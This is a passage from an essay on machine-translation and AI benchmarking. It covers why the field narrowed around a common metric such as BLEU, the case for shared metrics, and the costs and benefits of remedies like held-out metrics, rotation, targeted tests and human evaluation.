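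Koch and Peterson explain the narrowing partly by career incentives. If a high-status publication requires a record score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They also point out that neural networks could make better use of graphics chips and huge data sets than rival methods could, and that the companies that owned the data and the computers had little reason to pay for riskier research. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarking and the rise of large neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled, and the networks were harder to judge by anything else because people couldn't see how they worked.

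The evidence that AI research narrowed is strong, but the evidence about why is weaker. Paper counts would look much the same if the other approaches had simply been worse. AI research also stayed varied for a long time while using benchmarks, which suggests that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. This is consistent with the weight Koch and Peterson give to hardware, data and industry. They also credit benchmark-driven research with much of AI's progress, and think nobody can say whether a monoculture is better or worse than traditional basic science at producing knowledge.

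Parts of the argument fit machine translation well. In 2001 DARPA funded several very different kinds of system, and within a few years most leading systems were phrase-based. When neural translation arrived, nearly everyone switched again.

Koch and Peterson's account of AI fits machine translation poorly in two respects. BLEU remained the standard metric through the second switch, when the field replaced its main method, so a field can have one metric without being stuck with one method. Translation researchers also continued to run yearly contests with human judges, whereas Koch and Peterson describe an AI field in which slower forms of judgement, such as peer review and theory, lost influence.

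Their main complaint also differs from the one about BLEU. They object to what accuracy leaves out, such as how much data and electricity a method uses and whether anyone can explain its decisions. A program that labels more photographs correctly is still more accurate. BLEU had the same limitation, but it also measured translation quality poorly. A better metric such as COMET can measure quality more accurately, but its scores still don't reflect how much data or electricity went into producing a translation.

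### The case for a common metric

The careful human evaluation that critics tend to compare BLEU with was rare in the early days of the field. Church and Hestness recall that when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s, evaluation "was not a thing". According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers in the 1980s judged AI projects partly by the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". The managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them.

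When research groups share a test and a score, readers can compare their systems without rebuilding each one, as they would have to if every group used its own test and measure. This also makes it harder to hide a weak result behind confident claims. Liberman credited DARPA's evaluations with protecting research from the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had complained about. He also noted that researchers who had resented formal tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

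The evaluations also made it easier to join the field. According to the abstract of a talk at AAAS (2011), a large American science meeting, DARPA's programme was an attempt to guard against fraud, but it also turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate. The abstract suggests that lower barriers to entry and faster communication may have been the most important effects. Liberman recalled that many groups took part without funding because they wanted to belong to the community. BLEU had a similar effect in translation, where a student with a computer and some parallel text could get a result that others understood.

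This advantage has shrunk. Branford and Kraft point out that competitive AI systems now cost so much to build that the prestige of leading a ranking increasingly goes to laboratories with industry money. Although the score is still free to calculate, few universities can afford to train a top-ranked system.

Perhaps the strongest argument for a common metric is that it can force people to accept a method they dislike. In 1987 DARPA compared a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won narrowly, and it won decisively the next year against a larger field. Neural networks also had a poor reputation before 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson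 says there was "a lot of stigma" around them, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept them. In translation, a lead of about five BLEU points made Stanford's neural system of 2015 difficult to ignore.

These examples all involve large gains that the metric could detect. A common metric helps an unpopular idea in that situation but hurts one it is biased against, and BLEU has done both.

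Moritz Hardt gives a further defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise keeping test data secret, but researchers published theirs and competed on the same examples for years. In theory, this should have produced models that did well only on those examples.

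The accuracy of ImageNet models often changed from one data set to another, but their order held up well. Researchers built ImageNot, a data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found much the same with newly collected test photographs. On one of the new sets, the 13 leading models each lost between half a point and one point of accuracy, but none moved by more than one place.

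A likely reason is that a harder test set lowers every model's score by a similar amount. Hardt thinks the field was partly lucky, and small differences are less dependable. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which the winner often depended on the test set, or in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported gain.

Hardt's evidence is a weaker defence of BLEU because it concerns the data, whereas BLEU's critics object to the metric. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists both as parts of a benchmark, along with the problem and the public ranking. The ImageNet studies changed the data and kept the metric, which was the share of correct labels. If BLEU penalises a system's wording on one test set, it will probably do so on the next, so the ranking can stay the same across test sets and still be wrong.

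### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Not everyone thinks that better scores are the answer. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, complained of "better and better numbers, but less and less insight" and compared the literature to a giant leaderboard. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, argue against tables of scores in computational linguistics altogether. Without some common measure, though, researchers would lose the benefits that DARPA's evaluations brought. Most practical proposals keep measurement and try to reduce the harm:

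| Remedy | What it helps with | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | Mistakes peculiar to one metric | Mistakes they share | Low |
| Rotating metrics | Lock-in and long-term tuning | Harder comparisons over time | Moderate |
| Held-out metrics | Scores inflated by optimisation | Fails if the metrics are related | Low, but needs secrecy |
| Targeted tests | Rare errors that matter to readers | Covers only known problems | High to build, low to run |
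| Regular human evaluation | Bias against unusual systems | Slow and noisy | High |

Reporting several metrics is the obvious first step, because it takes almost no extra work. The metrics should differ as much as possible, as chrF and a learned metric do, because in the model a related metric adds little. Authors should also choose the metrics before seeing the results, because with five metrics and no agreed choice, almost anyone can find one that makes their results look good. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that AI developers use the benchmarks they highlight as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing.

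Combining several metrics into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to counting votes. Suppose system A scores 90 and 70 on two metrics, B scores 88 and 73, and C scores 80 and 60. The organisers rescale each metric so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then take the average. B wins by 0.90 to 0.88. Then a very weak system enters, scoring 80 and 20. This widens the range of scores on the second metric, so A's shortfall there is smaller after rescaling, and A now wins by 0.97 to 0.90 even though A's and B's original scores are the same. Organisers can choose a scale that is less sensitive to weak entries, but Hardt notes that no method of combining rankings is perfect.

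Rotation would mean replacing the main metric every few years. Developers would have less time to tune their systems to its peculiarities, and an idea that had scored unfairly low on one metric could be judged again on the next. But scores from different periods would no longer be comparable. Researchers could solve much of this by publishing their systems' translations, so that anyone could score old output with a new metric. They would also have to validate each new metric, and a replacement with the same errors as the old one would change little. Nobody seems to have tried planned rotation in translation research, so its value there is uncertain.

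A held-out metric is one that developers don't use to build or select their systems. In the model, the winner by the first metric gains 1.87 on that metric. If a second metric has independent errors, the correlation between the two metrics is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the winner gains 0.47 on the second. If the second metric's correlation with true quality is known to be 0.5, dividing its gain by 0.5 gives the true gain, 0.93. But if the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner gains about 1.59 on the second metric. That looks like independent confirmation of a large improvement, although the true gain is still 0.93. XCOMET scores seem to have been misleading in this way for translations chosen with MetricX.

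Organisers can keep a held-out metric secret until a contest is over, but they can't keep it secret for ordinary papers, and it loses some of its value once developers know about it. Secrecy also corrects only for developers optimising for the metric, which can still be just as biased against an unusual system as a public one.

Targeted tests are the best way to detect an improvement that affects few words. The contrastive tests for pronouns revealed gains that barely changed BLEU scores, and they are easy to run once built. But each problem needs its own test in each language, and a researcher has to know about the problem in advance. Developers can also tune their systems to a targeted test, so it works better alongside a general measure than as a replacement for one. *Position* goes further and argues that researchers should design experiments around the idea in a paper instead of competing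 for small gains on a benchmark.

Only human evaluation can show whether the other measures are right, but it is also flawed and is much too slow for daily development. A group can save a lot of effort by using a metric to draw up a shortlist. Suppose that, in the model, people judge only the five of the 20 ideas that score highest on the metric, and choose the best of those. If they make no mistakes, the expected true gain is about 1.65, compared with 0.93 for the metric alone and 1.87 for judging all 20, which takes four times as much work.

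This is close to what BLEU's inventors intended, but it fails if the metric is biased, because the unusual idea that scored −0.07 would probably never reach the shortlist. A group could guard against that by always sending the judges a few unusual ideas that scored low, or a few ideas chosen at random. In 2026, WMT decided to have people evaluate nearly every system, which is a more expensive version of the same precaution. It spreads the cost across the field, so a small team with an unconventional system doesn't have to pay for its own judges.
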